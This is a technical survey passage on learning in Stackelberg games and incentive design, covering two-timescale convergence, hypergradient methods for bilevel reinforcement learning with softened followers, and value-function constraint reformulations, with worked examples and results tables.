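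The proof compares these updates with differential equations that have no noise. On the follower's timescale, the leader hardly moves, so the follower behaves as if x were fixed and approaches r(x). On the leader's timescale, the follower is always close to r(x), so the leader's path approaches that of

dx/dt = −Df₁(x, r(x)).

This is gradient descent on the leader's cost along the follower's response curve. If the equation has a stable resting point that attracts the path, the leader converges to it.

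The theorem assumes much of what convergence requires. For each x, the follower's learning must settle at a single response r(x) from any start. The leader's differential equation must also have a resting point that attracts every path, and the iterates must stay bounded. The local version of the theorem requires these conditions only near one equilibrium, but both players must start near it.

| Game | Conditions | What Fiez and colleagues prove |
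|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | Global stability, as above | Convergence to a differential Stackelberg equilibrium, with probability 1 |
| General-sum | Global stability, as above | Convergence to a stable attractor, which may not be such an equilibrium |
| General-sum | Start near a differential Stackelberg equilibrium, with local stability | Convergence to that equilibrium, with probability 1 |
| General-sum | Iterates have reached the neighbourhood of a stable equilibrium | After a finite time they stay within ε of it, with high probability |

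The finite-time result in the last row does not show that the players will reach the neighbourhood, or bound how long they take to do so. Its probability bound contains constants that depend on the game. The result is most useful to a designer who already has a good incentive and wants to know whether continued learning will keep it.

The results extend to several followers who learn at the same rate if, for every x, their game has one Nash equilibrium to which their learning converges from any starting point. Games that meet the diagonal strict convexity condition used by Vasileiou and colleagues have this property.

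The difference in speed can determine which equilibrium the players reach. *Nested Extremum Seeking Converges to Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2026) analyses learners that estimate slopes by slightly oscillating their own choices. The same dynamics bring the players near either a Nash or a Stackelberg equilibrium, depending on how the designer scales the dynamics' parameters. If the follower is fast enough to respond during the leader's oscillations, the slope the leader measures includes that response.

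### Why the zero-sum proof fails in general-sum games

For zero-sum games, Fiez and colleagues prove that every stable resting point of the leader's and follower's dynamics is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. Near a resting point, the matrix J determines how the dynamics behave. Its rows are

(D₁(Df₁), D₂(Df₁)) and (D₂₁f₂, D₂²f₂),

and the point is stable if all its eigenvalues have positive real parts.

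Write f₁ = f and f₂ = −f. At a resting point D₂f = 0, and the upper right block of J becomes

D₂(Df₁) = D₁₂f − D₁₂f (D₂²f)⁻¹ D₂²f = 0.

When an off-diagonal block of J is zero, the eigenvalues of J are those of its two diagonal blocks, D²f₁ and D₂²f₂. Stability therefore requires both blocks to be positive definite, as does the definition of the equilibrium.

In a general-sum game, the block contains the leader's curvature D₂²f₁ and the inverse of the follower's curvature D₂²f₂, which are unrelated and need not cancel. The follower's condition D₂f₂ = 0 also no longer implies D₂f₁ = 0. The eigenvalues of J then depend on all four blocks, and can have positive real parts even if those of a diagonal block don't.

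For example, let the leader minimise x² − 1.5y² and the follower minimise xy − y²/2. The total derivative is 2x − 3y, and the rows of J are (2, −3) and (1, −1). If the leader learns at 0.8 times the follower's speed, both players converge to (0, 0), although y = 0 is the follower's worst possible response to x = 0. The leader's movements keep pulling the follower back to a point it would otherwise leave. If the leader learns at less than half the follower's speed, the point is unstable. The two-timescale theorem excludes this follower because it assumes that the follower's learning settles when x is fixed. But the published version also analyses fixed learning rates, and a designer who uses those could still converge to such a point.

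Fiez and colleagues note that general-sum dynamics can also cycle forever. Even when the dynamics converge, they may spiral. In the quadratic incentive problem, the rows of J are (0.5, 1) and (−1, 1), so its eigenvalues are complex with positive real parts. The players therefore spiral in to x = 2/3 if they learn at the same speed, but they converge without spiralling if the leader learns at most a fifth as fast as the follower.

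Fiez and colleagues prove that, with fixed learning rates and no noise, the distance to a nearby equilibrium shrinks geometrically if J plus its transpose is positive definite after the leader's rows of J are scaled by its speed relative to the follower's. In the quadratic problem, this condition requires the leader's speed to be more than about 0.27 times the follower's, but learning also converges at slower speeds, so the condition is stricter than necessary. They also show that the dynamics almost never converge to a saddle point, even in general-sum games.

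Plain gradient play, in which both players follow their direct gradients, can fail even in zero-sum games. Wang, Zhang and Ba (2019), in *On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally*, give the example f(x, y) = −3x² − y² + 4xy, which the leader minimises and the follower maximises. The follower's best response is y = 2x, which reduces the leader's objective to x², so the solution is (0, 0). If both players use the same learning rate, however, they move away from the solution for almost every starting point. They converge to it only if the leader's learning rate is less than a third of the follower's.

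Wang and colleagues correct the follower's step instead of slowing the leader. Whenever the leader changes x, the follower adds the resulting change in its best response, Dr times the change in x, to its usual gradient step. They extend this method to general-sum games with similar local guarantees. In the example where both players converge to the follower's worst response, the correction makes that point unstable whatever the leader's speed. But the designer must control how the follower learns, which is possible in a simulation but not with taxpayers or another company's software.

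*A Fast and High-Accuracy Finite-Time Sliding-Mode Algorithm* (2026) uses both players' curvature to make valid equilibria attracting and other stationary points repelling. The algorithm reached a valid local equilibrium in all 500 trials on nonconvex games, taking a median of 26 iterations. The next-fastest methods that also succeeded in every trial took a median of 456.

### The duopoly and torus experiments

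Fiez and colleagues tested their two-speed method on games whose equilibria they could compute directly. In the first game, two firms choose how much of a good to produce, and the price is 100 minus their total output. Each unit costs the leader 5 and the follower 2. The noise in each update has a variance of 10.

| | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
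| Nash equilibrium, exact | 30.67 | 33.67 | 940 | 1,133 |
| Plain gradient play, simulated | 30.67 | 33.67 | 944 | 1,115 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, exact | 46 | 26 | 1,058 | 676 |
| Two-speed method, simulated | 46 | 26 | 1,048 | 660 |

The total derivative accounts for the difference. At the Nash equilibrium, the leader's direct gradient is zero. But the follower cuts its output by half a unit for each unit the leader adds, and that cut raises the price. This indirect effect is worth about 15 to the leader per extra unit, so the leader increases its output. The experiment confirms that the method finds the right kind of equilibrium, but each version of this game has only one equilibrium, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when there are several.

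The torus game has more than one. Each player chooses an angle θᵢ and pays the cost

−αᵢ cos(θᵢ − π/8) + cos(θᵢ − θⱼ),

with α = 1 for the leader and 1.3 for the follower. Both want to be near the angle π/8 but far from each other. There are two Stackelberg equilibria, at (−0.53, 1.25) and (1.31, −0.46), and the starting point determines which one the players reach. The two are mirror images with the same costs, −0.81 for the leader and −1.05 for the follower, so the leader loses nothing by starting in the wrong place. In a less symmetric game it could. At the Nash equilibria the costs are −0.77 and −1.3, so leading gains the leader 0.04 and costs the follower 0.25.

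The follower's step size in this experiment was 1/√k. The convergence theorem requires the squared step sizes to have a finite sum, and these do not, so the run's success is evidence of how the method performs in practice but does not test the theorem.

### Stackelberg actor-critic

Zheng and colleagues apply the total derivative to reinforcement learning with a single agent. Actor-critic methods train two components together. The actor is the policy, with parameters θ, and the critic estimates the policy's Q-function, with parameters w. The actor maximises J(θ, w), the return that the critic predicts, and the critic minimises its prediction error E(θ, w). In the usual version each follows its own gradient. If the actor is the leader, it instead follows

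∇θJ − (∇wθE)ᵀ (∇w²E)⁻¹ ∇wJ,

which takes into account how the critic's estimates will change with the policy.

The convergence theorem is local. If (θ*, w*) is a stable differential Stackelberg equilibrium, learning that starts within some neighbourhood of it converges to it with probability 1, provided that the actor learns on the slower timescale and the gradient estimates are unbiased. The theorem does not give the size of the neighbourhood or the quality of the policy at the equilibrium.

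Zheng and colleagues illustrate the method with a one-step problem in which the reward is −θ²/5 and the critic predicts wθ. The usual updates circle the solution (0, 0) many times before reaching it, while the Stackelberg updates go there almost directly. But the second derivative of the critic's error with respect to w is 2θ², which is zero at the solution. This makes the follower's Hessian singular there, so the theorem does not cover this example.

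In simulated control tasks, the versions with the actor as leader matched or beat the standard algorithms. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the Stackelberg version with one critic step per actor step did better than the standard version with 80 critic steps. The improvement was smaller for soft actor-critic, which already includes an entropy bonus. These results show that the indirect term can help when one designer controls both learners. They are weaker evidence about incentive design, where the follower has its own reward and the leader must estimate derivatives that pass through the follower's learned policy.

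### When convergence is global

Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Equilibria via Incentives*, prove convergence to the designer's best incentive from any starting point. As in the two-speed method, the designer updates the incentive before the agents reach equilibrium. In each round, every agent takes one learning step, and the designer takes one step using the total derivative at the agents' current actions. This estimate is wrong at first but becomes exact if the agents converge.

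The proof needs one condition on the agents' game and another on the designer's objective. Let vᵢ(y) be agent i's marginal reward when the agents' actions are y, and let y* be the equilibrium under the current incentive. The agents' equilibrium must be strongly stable, meaning that for some positive weights λᵢ,

Σ λᵢ ⟨vᵢ(y), yᵢ* − yᵢ⟩ ≥ D(y*, y) for every y,

where D measures distance. In other words, wherever the agents are, their combined incentives point towards the equilibrium, and do so more strongly the further away they are. This rules out a second equilibrium.

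A designer who knows the agents' rewards can check this by adding the matrix with entries λᵢ ∂vᵢ/∂yⱼ to its transpose. If D is half the squared distance, the equilibrium is strongly stable when all eigenvalues of the sum are below −2. This test is close to the diagonal strict convexity condition of Vasileiou and colleagues, but with a fixed margin. The game between the two firms that share a well passes the test, since the eigenvalues are −3 and −5 when the weights are 1.

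The designer's cost after the agents have responded, f₁(x, r(x)), must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. The quadratic incentive problem satisfies this, with a curvature of 1.5, so x = 2/3 is the global optimum. The condition fails in the problem where the follower responds with y = x², because the curved response creates two minima, even though the follower is as well behaved as in the quadratic problem and the leader's cost is convex in x and y. Strong convexity is therefore hard to check from the leader's cost alone, since it also depends on the shape of the agents' response. Liu and colleagues note that without strong convexity their method can still converge to a local minimum.

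Under these conditions, and with smooth derivatives and unbiased noise, the expected squared distance to the best incentive after k rounds falls in proportion to k^(−2/3) when the agents' actions are unconstrained, and k^(−2/7) when the agents choose probabilities. At these rates, reducing that distance by a factor of ten takes about 32 times as many rounds with unconstrained actions and about 3,200 times as many with probabilities. The rates are upper bounds on the error, so learning may be faster in practice.

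Liu and colleagues tested the unconstrained method on emission taxes for 100 competing firms. It took 813 iterations, compared with 519 and 626 for two methods that solve for the firms' equilibrium before every tax change. But each iteration was much faster, so it finished in 2.1 seconds, while the other two took 71.6 and 11.3 seconds.

Many games have several equilibria and fail the stability condition. The method can still work if the agents' game is strongly monotone near each equilibrium, meaning that the agents' incentives point towards it, but it leads to whichever equilibrium the agents' learning reaches. If the equilibria form a connected set, the matrix in the total derivative becomes singular. For this case, Liu and colleagues assume that the agents choose somewhat randomly, which adds an entropy-like term to their rewards and makes the equilibrium unique. The designer's guarantee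 then applies to these noisier agents and still requires a strongly convex objective.

They used such a term in a test with tolls on 20 links of the Sioux Falls road network. The method mixes a small, shrinking amount of uniform choice into the drivers' route probabilities to keep the probabilities away from zero early on. The algorithm failed after a few iterations without this mixing. When they included it, the step sizes from the theorem gave the fastest and most stable convergence of the settings they tried.

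## Gradients that pass through the follower's learned policy

The total derivative is useful only if a small change in the incentive produces a small change in the follower's behaviour. But a follower that solves an MDP exactly takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state. As the leader raises a payment, the Q-values rise smoothly, but the follower's choice stays the same until a different action has the highest Q-value, and then it switches completely.

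In the two-by-two game, suppose the leader commits to action 2 and offers the follower a payment x for also playing 2. The follower switches to action 2 only if x is at least 0.7. Below 0.7, a small change in x doesn't change the follower's action, so the leader's gradient is zero. Above 0.7, the gradient only points towards paying less. The leader benefits from paying only because the follower switches, and the gradient doesn't capture that jump. An MDP with many states can have many such jumps.

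### A softened best response

Entropy regularisation removes the jumps. The follower now maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, bₜ) + τH(sₜ) ) ],

where b is the follower's action, H(s) = −Σ π(b | s) log π(b | s) is the entropy of its policy in state s, and the temperature τ > 0 sets the size of the bonus for random behaviour. The best response is then unique and has the Boltzmann form

π(b | s) = exp( (Q_F(s, b) − V_F(s)) / τ ), with V_F(s) = τ log Σ exp( Q_F(s, b) / τ ).

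Here Q_F and V_F are the follower's optimal values, including the bonus. Every action has a positive probability that changes smoothly with the Q-values. In the two-by-two game, the follower plays action 2 with probability p = 1/(1 + exp((0.7 − x)/τ)). At τ = 0.1, p rises from 0.12 at x = 0.5 to 0.50 at x = 0.7 and 0.88 at x = 0.9.

### The direct term and the influence term

Let Q_L(s, b) be the leader's expected return if the follower takes action b in state s and then follows its policy. The leader's benefit B(s, b) is Q_L(s, b) minus the average of Q_L(s, ·) over the follower's policy. It is positive for actions that are better for the leader than what the follower does on average. Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, give the leader's hypergradient as

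∇J(x) = direct term + E[ Σ γᵗ B(sₜ, bₜ) ∇Q_F(sₜ, bₜ) / τ ].

The direct term is the effect of x on the leader's return with the follower's policy held fixed. The rest of the gradient is the influence term, which follows from the Boltzmann form of the follower's policy. This form gives ∇ log π(b | s) = (∇Q_F(s, b) − ∇V_F(s))/τ, and the policy gradient formula weights these changes by Q_L. Terms that are the same for every action in a state cancel, so ∇V_F drops out and B can replace Q_L. The resulting formula has no inverse Hessian, unlike the general formula for the total derivative.

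In the two-by-two game with x = 0.7, τ = 0.1 and a cost weight of 0.25, the follower plays each action half the time. The direct term is −0.25 × 0.5 = −0.125, the extra cost of a higher payment. The leader earns 0.725 if the follower plays 2 and 0.5 if it plays 1, so its benefit from action 2, relative to its average payoff, is 0.1125. Only the Q-value of action 2 depends on x, with derivative 1, so the influence term is 0.5 × 0.1125/0.1 = 0.5625. The total is about 0.44, so the leader should pay more.

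In a longer problem, the form of ∇Q_F depends on what the leader controls. For payments, Ma, Han and colleagues, in *Adaptive Incentive Design for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, show that it is a visit count. The derivative of Q_F(s, b) with respect to the payment for some other action in some other state is the discounted number of times the follower expects to take that action there, after starting with b in s. If the leader instead changes the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, b), then

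∇Q_F(s, b) = E[ Σ γᵗ⁺¹ V_F(sₜ₊₁) ∇ log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, bₜ) ],

where γ is the follower's discount factor and the sum starts from s and b. A leader can count visits by watching the follower, but it can't see V_F, the value that the follower places on each state.

### Methods for a follower whose reward is known

*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) lets the leader choose the parameters of the follower's reward function. Its main application is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a designer fits a reward function to people's comparisons between pairs of an agent's trajectories. The agent's policy generates those trajectories, so changing the reward also changes the data used to judge it. The influence term accounts for this effect, and the earlier methods the paper discusses omit that term. In simulated robotics tasks, PARL needed up to 63% fewer samples. Its stated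 error bound is of order 1/T after T episodes.

PARL uses the general formula, which includes the inverse of the follower's Hessian. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore assume that the follower has a single best set of policy parameters, and suggest tabular or softmax policies to meet this assumption. A softmax policy alone doesn't meet it if there is one parameter per action, because adding the same number to every parameter in a state leaves the policy unchanged. The best parameters then aren't unique, and the Hessian is singular. PARL's basic formulation also has no entropy bonus, so the best policy is usually deterministic, and a softmax policy approaches it only as its parameters go to infinity. A designer would have to restrict or regularise the parameters before inverting the Hessian.

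*Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (Thoma, Pásztor et al., 2024) proposes Hyper Policy Gradient Descent (HPGD), which estimates the hypergradient from samples. A random context, such as a follower's type, lets one model cover several followers. The leader needs only an approximate best response, which several standard learning algorithms can supply. To reach accuracy δ, HPGD takes on the order of δ⁻⁴ leader updates, each with about log(1/δ) follower iterations. Halving δ thus takes about 16 times as many leader updates but only a few more follower iterations per update. In tests on tax design and reward shaping, HPGD needed fewer leader updates than the methods it was compared with, and its noise sometimes helped it avoid poor local optima.

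Two later methods, SoBiRL (Yang, Gao and Yuan, 2025) and BC-HG (Kudo and colleagues, 2026), also estimate the hypergradient from samples. Kusaka and colleagues compare the requirements of these methods with those of their own, RE-HG.

| Method | Follower's reward | Second derivatives | Repeated visits to the same state and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARL | Yes | Yes | No |
| HPGD | Yes | No | Yes |
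| SoBiRL | Yes | No | Yes |
| BC-HG | Yes | No | No |
| RE-HG | No | No | No |

Estimating ∇Q_F well takes repeated visits to the same state and action, because it is an expectation over everything that might follow them. Restarting from the same point is possible in a simulator, but a traffic authority can't put a driver back at the same junction in the same traffic. BC-HG doesn't need restarts, though it still needs direct access to the follower's policy and value function.

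The leader's objective is rarely concave, even when the follower's response is smooth, so an accurate hypergradient generally guarantees only a stationary point.

### Learning payments from observed responses

Ma and colleagues drop the requirement that the leader know the follower's reward. Their leader offers side payments to one follower, knows the transition probabilities and the temperature, and observes the follower's trajectories after each change in the payments. Without estimating the follower's reward, it uses one batch of trajectories to estimate how its own return depends on the follower's action probabilities, and a second to estimate the visit counts.

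Over T rounds, the smallest expected squared gradient is at most proportional to 1/√T, which matches HPGD's δ⁻⁴ if δ is the length of the gradient. But the method can converge to a point that is poor for the leader, as the paper's own example shows. A follower chooses between one outcome worth 1 to the leader and 0 to itself, and another worth 0 to the leader and 1 to itself. The leader offers x for the first outcome, at a cost of x whether or not the follower earns it. The leader's objective is p − x, where p is the probability of the first outcome, and τ is 0.1.

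This function has two local maxima, one at x = 0, where the leader gets almost nothing, and the other at x ≈ 1.21, where it loses 0.32. A leader that starts above x ≈ 0.79 climbs to the second. If the cost is only x/2, the second maximum moves to x ≈ 1.29 and becomes the better one, worth 0.30. A leader that starts with no payment never reaches it, because the first small payment costs money and has almost no effect on the follower.

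The example also shows a gap in the theorem. At x = 0 the slope is about −1, but the leader stays there because it can't make the payment negative. The theorem bounds the ordinary gradient, which doesn't go to zero in this case. A correct version would have to ignore the part of the gradient that pushes payments below zero.

The proof also assumes that the gradient estimate is unbiased. But the algorithm estimates the follower's policy from the same trajectories it averages over, which in a one-step problem multiplies the first factor of the influence term by (N − 1)/N, where N is the number of trajectories. The reduction is only 5% with 20 trajectories, but with a single trajectory the estimate is always zero. Estimating the policy from a separate batch would fix this.

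In a small test problem, the leader could pay for one action in one state. Without payments, its expected return was 0.152. At cost weights from 0.1 to 0.3, its best payment was about 1.33, which raised its return before costs to 0.648. The best payment dropped to 0.108 at a weight of 0.4 and to zero at 0.5. So the leader's best payment can change abruptly with the cost weight even though the follower's response is smooth. With a weight of 0.2 and no knowledge of the follower's reward, the adaptive method came close to the solution for a known reward within 200 rounds, but it oscillated towards the end when it had only 20 trajectories per estimate.

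The leader must know the temperature τ, because the influence term is divided by it. A leader that believes τ is twice its true value halves that term and stops raising payments too early.

### When the leader changes the dynamics and the reward is hidden

A leader who changes transition probabilities needs V_F, and therefore something about the follower's reward. It could use inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that makes the observed behaviour optimal. The trouble is that many reward functions fit. For any function Φ of the state, the shaped reward

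r′(s, b) = r(s, b) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

leads to the same policy as r, but it lowers the follower's value in each state by Φ(s). Kusaka and colleagues show that this puts an arbitrary error into ∇Q_F, and hence into the hypergradient.

For example, a follower can stay at home, which is worth 0, or take a trip that ends at A with probability x and at B otherwise. The leader sets x = 0.5 and infers from the follower's choices that the trip is worth 0.5 to it. A could be worth 1 and B worth 0, or the reverse. Raising x makes the trip more attractive in the first case and less attractive in the second, so a leader that assumes the wrong reward gets an influence term with the wrong sign. If the leader also observes the follower at x = 0.6, it can tell the cases apart, because the trip is then worth 0.6 in the first and 0.4 in the second.

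This problem doesn't arise when the leader sets only payments, because the transition probabilities stay fixed. Ma and colleagues prove that shaping the follower's reward leaves the leader's optimal payments unchanged, so such a leader can use any of the shaped rewards.

RE-HG exploits the fact that a learning leader keeps changing x anyway. Kusaka and colleagues assume that the follower's reward is linear, r(s, b) = ⟨ω, φ(s, b)⟩, with known features φ and unknown weights ω. In round k, inverse reinforcement learning returns weights ωₖ that are correct except in directions that the follower's behaviour doesn't reveal. These directions are the kernel of a matrix Σₖ, which measures how much the discounted future features vary with the follower's choice of action. The leader then solves

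(Σ₁ + … + Σ_K) ω = Σ₁ω₁ + … + Σ_Kω_K.

A direction remains unknown only if it was hidden in every round. If the summed matrix has full rank, except possibly in the direction that adds the same constant to every reward, the solution is the true reward up to a constant, which does not affect the hypergradient.

With limited data, sampling noise turns the zero eigenvalues of Σₖ into small positive ones. RE-HG therefore sets eigenvalues below a threshold to zero and the rest to one. It then computes how a surrogate follower with the estimated reward would respond, simulates that response, and takes a gradient step. The leader still needs a model of the environment or a simulator.

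Kusaka and colleagues prove that the reward can be recovered in this way, and that the error in the hypergradient is at most proportional to the error in the reward weights. They do not prove that the leader's updates converge, even to a stationary point. Their first result for noisy data assumes independent estimates from a fixed sequence of incentives, but the algorithm chooses each incentive from earlier data. A second result allows for this dependence, but it covers a variant that computes the matrices from separate or earlier data, not the algorithm they ran.

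Convergence could also hinder recovery. The noisy-data results require the smallest relevant eigenvalue of the summed matrix to keep growing, but a leader whose incentive settles stops supplying new dynamics. In three runs, however, the summed matrix stayed well conditioned for 400 rounds. A designer could also deliberately keep varying the incentive slightly.

#### Tests against a leader with full information

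In a three-state game, the leader gets a reward of 1 each time the follower moves from the first state to the second. The follower's goal is to go on to the third, but the leader can force it back, which gives the follower a penalty of 1. If the leader always does this, the follower learns to avoid the second state and the leader gets no reward. RE-HG learned not to force the follower back, as did an "oracle" given the true rewards and dynamics. A version of RE-HG without the influence term learned to force it back every time. These results come from three training runs per method.

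A harder test involved heating and cooling a building with eight zones. The leader set the insulation and airflow, and the follower ran the climate control. The follower's objective gave the most weight to an office that it could not heat or cool directly.

| Method | Leader's return (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| RE-HG | −129.6 |
| No influence term | −153.2 |
| Oracle, with the influence term scaled down | −154.2 |
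| Oracle, best of the retuned learning rates | −170.5 |

The oracle did worse than a leader that ignored its influence on the follower, even though the oracle used the exact hypergradient. Kusaka and colleagues attribute this to the follower's steep reward, which made the influence term so large that it outweighed the other terms and led the oracle to a poor local optimum. RE-HG's truncated estimates were smaller and smoother. The oracle improved considerably when they made the follower's reward depend less on the one office. RE-HG had an advantage here because it distorted the gradient in a helpful way, and no theorem guarantees that this will happen in other problems.

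RE-HG also worked with followers that were not quite optimal. When the follower reacted 35% less strongly than it should have, the leader's return rose to −99.7 under RE-HG, because RE-HG fitted its reward estimate to what the follower actually did. With the oracle, which assumed an exact best response, the leader's return stayed at around −153.

### Followers who play against each other

When the followers interact, the leader has to differentiate through their equilibrium. Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Differentiable Arbitrating in Zero-sum Markov Games*, do this for two followers with opposite rewards. The derivation is the same as for a single follower. If φ contains both players' policy parameters and u(φ, x) contains each player's gradient of its own return, the equilibrium φ* of the regularised game changes with x at the rate

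∇φ* = −(D_φ u)⁻¹ D_x u,

where D_φ and D_x are derivatives with respect to φ and x. The matrix D_φ u includes the effect of each player's policy on the other's incentives, so the formula captures how the two adjust together.

The convergence theorem bounds the smallest squared gradient after T updates by 4LM/(T + 1), where M bounds the size of the leader's objective and L bounds how fast its gradient can change. This rate is faster than the 1/√T of Ma and colleagues, but the theorem assumes that the leader has the exact equilibrium and gradient at every step. It also assumes that L is finite rather than deriving this from the game. The gradient formula extends to more players and other rewards if the game is monotone, a condition that makes the regularised equilibrium unique, but the convergence proof covers only two-player zero-sum followers.

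In the experiments, the leader placed rewards on a small grid to make the players explore more of it. The two games were a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players collect their resources first, and a predator chasing its prey. The gradient method needed about 5 leader updates, compared with about 12 for Bayesian optimisation and 100 for a grid search. Each update took 3.5 hours, compared with 3 for Bayesian optimisation, but the gradient method still finished in about half the time. The leader had only two numbers to choose, which favours the methods without gradients, since the computation they need grows quickly with the number of parameters. The players learned with a neural-network method that has no convergence guarantee, so the runs support the gradient formula but do not test the theorem.

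### Leaving out the influence term

The influence term is the difficult part of all these methods. *Learning in Stackelberg Mean Field Games* (Zeng, Evans and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which the leader can ignore it. The followers form a mean-field population, and the leader's reward depends on the population's distribution over states. The paper's algorithm, AC-SMFG, updates the leader's policy, a representative follower's policy and an estimate of the distribution in the same loop. The leader follows only its direct gradient, treating the current distribution as fixed.

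Let g be the leader's full gradient and d the direct part, both evaluated with the followers at equilibrium. The condition, called gradient alignment, requires constants η₁ and η₂ such that, for every leader policy,

η₁⟨g, d⟩ ≥ ‖g‖² and η₂⟨g, d⟩ ≥ ‖d‖².

So unless g and d are both zero, they form an acute angle, and a small enough step along d improves the leader's objective. Earlier work assumed that the leader's reward didn't depend on the population and that the leader's actions didn't affect the followers. Gradient alignment allows both kinds of dependence.

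Under this and other conditions, the smallest expected squared gradient after k rounds falls roughly as k^(−1/2), with two samples per round. Reducing it tenfold takes about 100 times as many rounds, compared with about 316 times as many for an earlier single-loop method for bilevel problems, which had a rate of k^(−2/5). All the step sizes shrink at the same rate, so the leader is slower than the followers only by a constant factor, unlike in the two-timescale proofs of Fiez and colleagues. The theorem does not list gradient alignment among its assumptions, but the surrounding text presents it as necessary, and incentive payments illustrate why it is needed.

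If an incentive's only direct effect is its cost, d always points towards paying less. In the two-by-two game with τ = 0.1 and a cost weight of 0.25, the leader's best payment is about 0.88. At every lower payment, g is positive and d is negative. At the best payment, g is zero but d is not, which violates the second inequality whatever η₂ is. A leader who follows d lowers the payment to zero, as in the quadratic incentive problem. The same happens with any incentive of this kind that is worth offering, unless its marginal cost is zero at the optimum.

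The condition is restrictive in other games too. It implies that g and d are zero at exactly the same policies, so the leader has the same stationary points whether or not it accounts for the followers' response. The duopoly that Fiez and colleagues simulated violates the condition, because only the direct gradient is zero at its Nash equilibrium. Gradient alignment therefore excludes many games in which a leader would want to commit to a strategy other than its Nash strategy.

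Zeng and colleagues compared AC-SMFG with other methods in three simulated economies, with 30 runs of each. The leader's reward rose faster than under existing mean-field methods. In the economy where the leader used bonuses and penalties to steer firms towards a target inventory level, AC-SMFG roughly matched a neural-network method that trains the leader and followers together. Good results in such a game do not establish that the game satisfies the condition.

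### What the softened follower costs the leader

Every method here that relies on entropy regularisation finds an incentive for a follower that behaves somewhat randomly. If the real follower behaves this way, as people often seem to, the model is appropriate and the designer's task is to estimate τ. If the entropy bonus was added only so that the gradient exists, the designer has solved a slightly different problem from the intended one. The table shows the difference in the two-by-two game, with a cost weight of 0.25. Its last column gives the leader's objective when the leader offers the same payment to a follower that maximises exactly.

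| Temperature τ | Best payment | Slope at zero payment | Leader's objective, softened follower | Leader's objective, exact follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0 | – | 0.725 |
| 0.01 | 0.74 | 2 × 10⁻²⁹ | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.003 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

At τ = 0.1, the leader overpays an exact follower by 0.18. At τ = 0.5, it offers too little to change an exact follower's behaviour, so it gets 0.5, the same as without payments. A very low temperature makes the answer nearly right, but the slope at zero payment is then so small that a leader starting there would never move.

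In an MDP the entropy bonus also accumulates over time, up to τ log(number of actions)/(1 − γ). With four actions, τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, this is about 2.8. A softened follower may therefore give up a reward of 1 just to reach states where it can act more randomly, which an exact follower would never do.

Wang and colleagues cite a bound on this kind of error. An ε/2-optimal equilibrium of the regularised game is ε-optimal in the original one if the regularisation weight is at most (1 − γ)ε/(2(log m + log n)), where m and n are the numbers of actions. For two players with four actions each, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the weight can be at most 0.0018. The bound limits the players' gain from deviating but doesn't limit the leader's loss, which can be large near a tie.

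Zeng and colleagues can't make the temperature small, because they need a large one to ensure the population has a single equilibrium. They note that without regularisation, even the mean-field game among the followers alone remains unsolved in general.

A designer can also start with a high temperature and lower it in stages. In the two-by-two game, the payment then goes from zero to 0.65, then to 0.88 and finally to 0.74, with a usable slope at the start of each stage. But the convergence theorems of Ma, Wang and Zeng and their colleagues all assume a fixed temperature.

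## Methods that replace the follower's problem with a constraint

Hypergradient methods need the follower's response to change smoothly with the incentive. The leader can avoid differentiating that response by choosing both the incentive and the follower's policy, subject to the constraint that this policy earns the follower as much as its best response would.

### The value-function constraint

Let x be the payments, θ the parameters of all the followers' policies, and f(x, θ) the leader's return minus the weighted cost of the payments. Wei and colleagues write the leader's problem as

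maximise f(x, θ) over x and θ, subject to q(x, θ) ≥ 0, where q(x, θ) = Σ [ Vᵢ(θᵢ; x) − Vᵢ*(x) ].

Here Vᵢ is follower i's return under the policy the leader has picked for it, and Vᵢ* is the highest return it could get with the same payments. No term in the sum can be positive, so the sum reaches zero only if every follower's policy is a best response. We call −q the followers' shortfall.

All of a follower's best responses give it the same return, so the constraint is well defined even when the best response isn't unique. Differentiating the constraint also requires no Hessian. Changing the payments affects Vᵢ* both directly and through the best response, but the second effect is zero to first order because the follower's return is already at its maximum. This result is Danskin's theorem. *BOME! Bilevel Optimization Made Easy* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses it in the general algorithm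 that Wei and colleagues adapt.

The reformulation assumes optimistic tie-breaking. If several policies satisfy the constraint, the maximisation over θ selects the one that is best for the leader.

The drawback, as *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) points out, is that all the nonconvexity and nonsmoothness of the problem moves into the value function V*, which usually has no formula. In the two-by-two game, suppose the leader commits to action 2 and pays the follower x for also playing 2. Then V*(x) is the larger of 0.8 and 0.1 + x, which has a kink at x = 0.7, the payment the leader wants to find.

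### The algorithm of Wei, Han and Fu

Each round has four steps, with a step size ξ and a positive constant η.

1. Solve each follower's MDP under the current payments to get its best response.
2. Compute the multiplier λ = max( η − ⟨∇f, ∇q⟩ / ‖∇q‖², 0 ).
3. Update the payments: x ← Proj[ x + ξ(∇ₓf + λ∇ₓq) ].
4. Update the policies, using the old payments: θ ← Proj[ θ + ξ(∇_θ f + λ∇_θ q) ].

The first projection keeps the payments within their limits, such as being non-negative, and the second keeps the action probabilities valid.

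The multiplier λ is the smallest non-negative number for which the combined step raises q at a rate of at least η‖∇q‖². It is zero if improving the leader's objective already reduces the shortfall this fast, and otherwise it is just large enough to reach that rate. The designer doesn't have to guess a weight for the constraint in advance.

| | With respect to payments | With respect to policies |
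|---|---|---|
| **Gradient of f** | −w times the gradient of the cost | The leader's policy gradient |
| **Gradient of q** | Discounted visits under the chosen policies, minus visits under the best responses | Each follower's own policy gradient |

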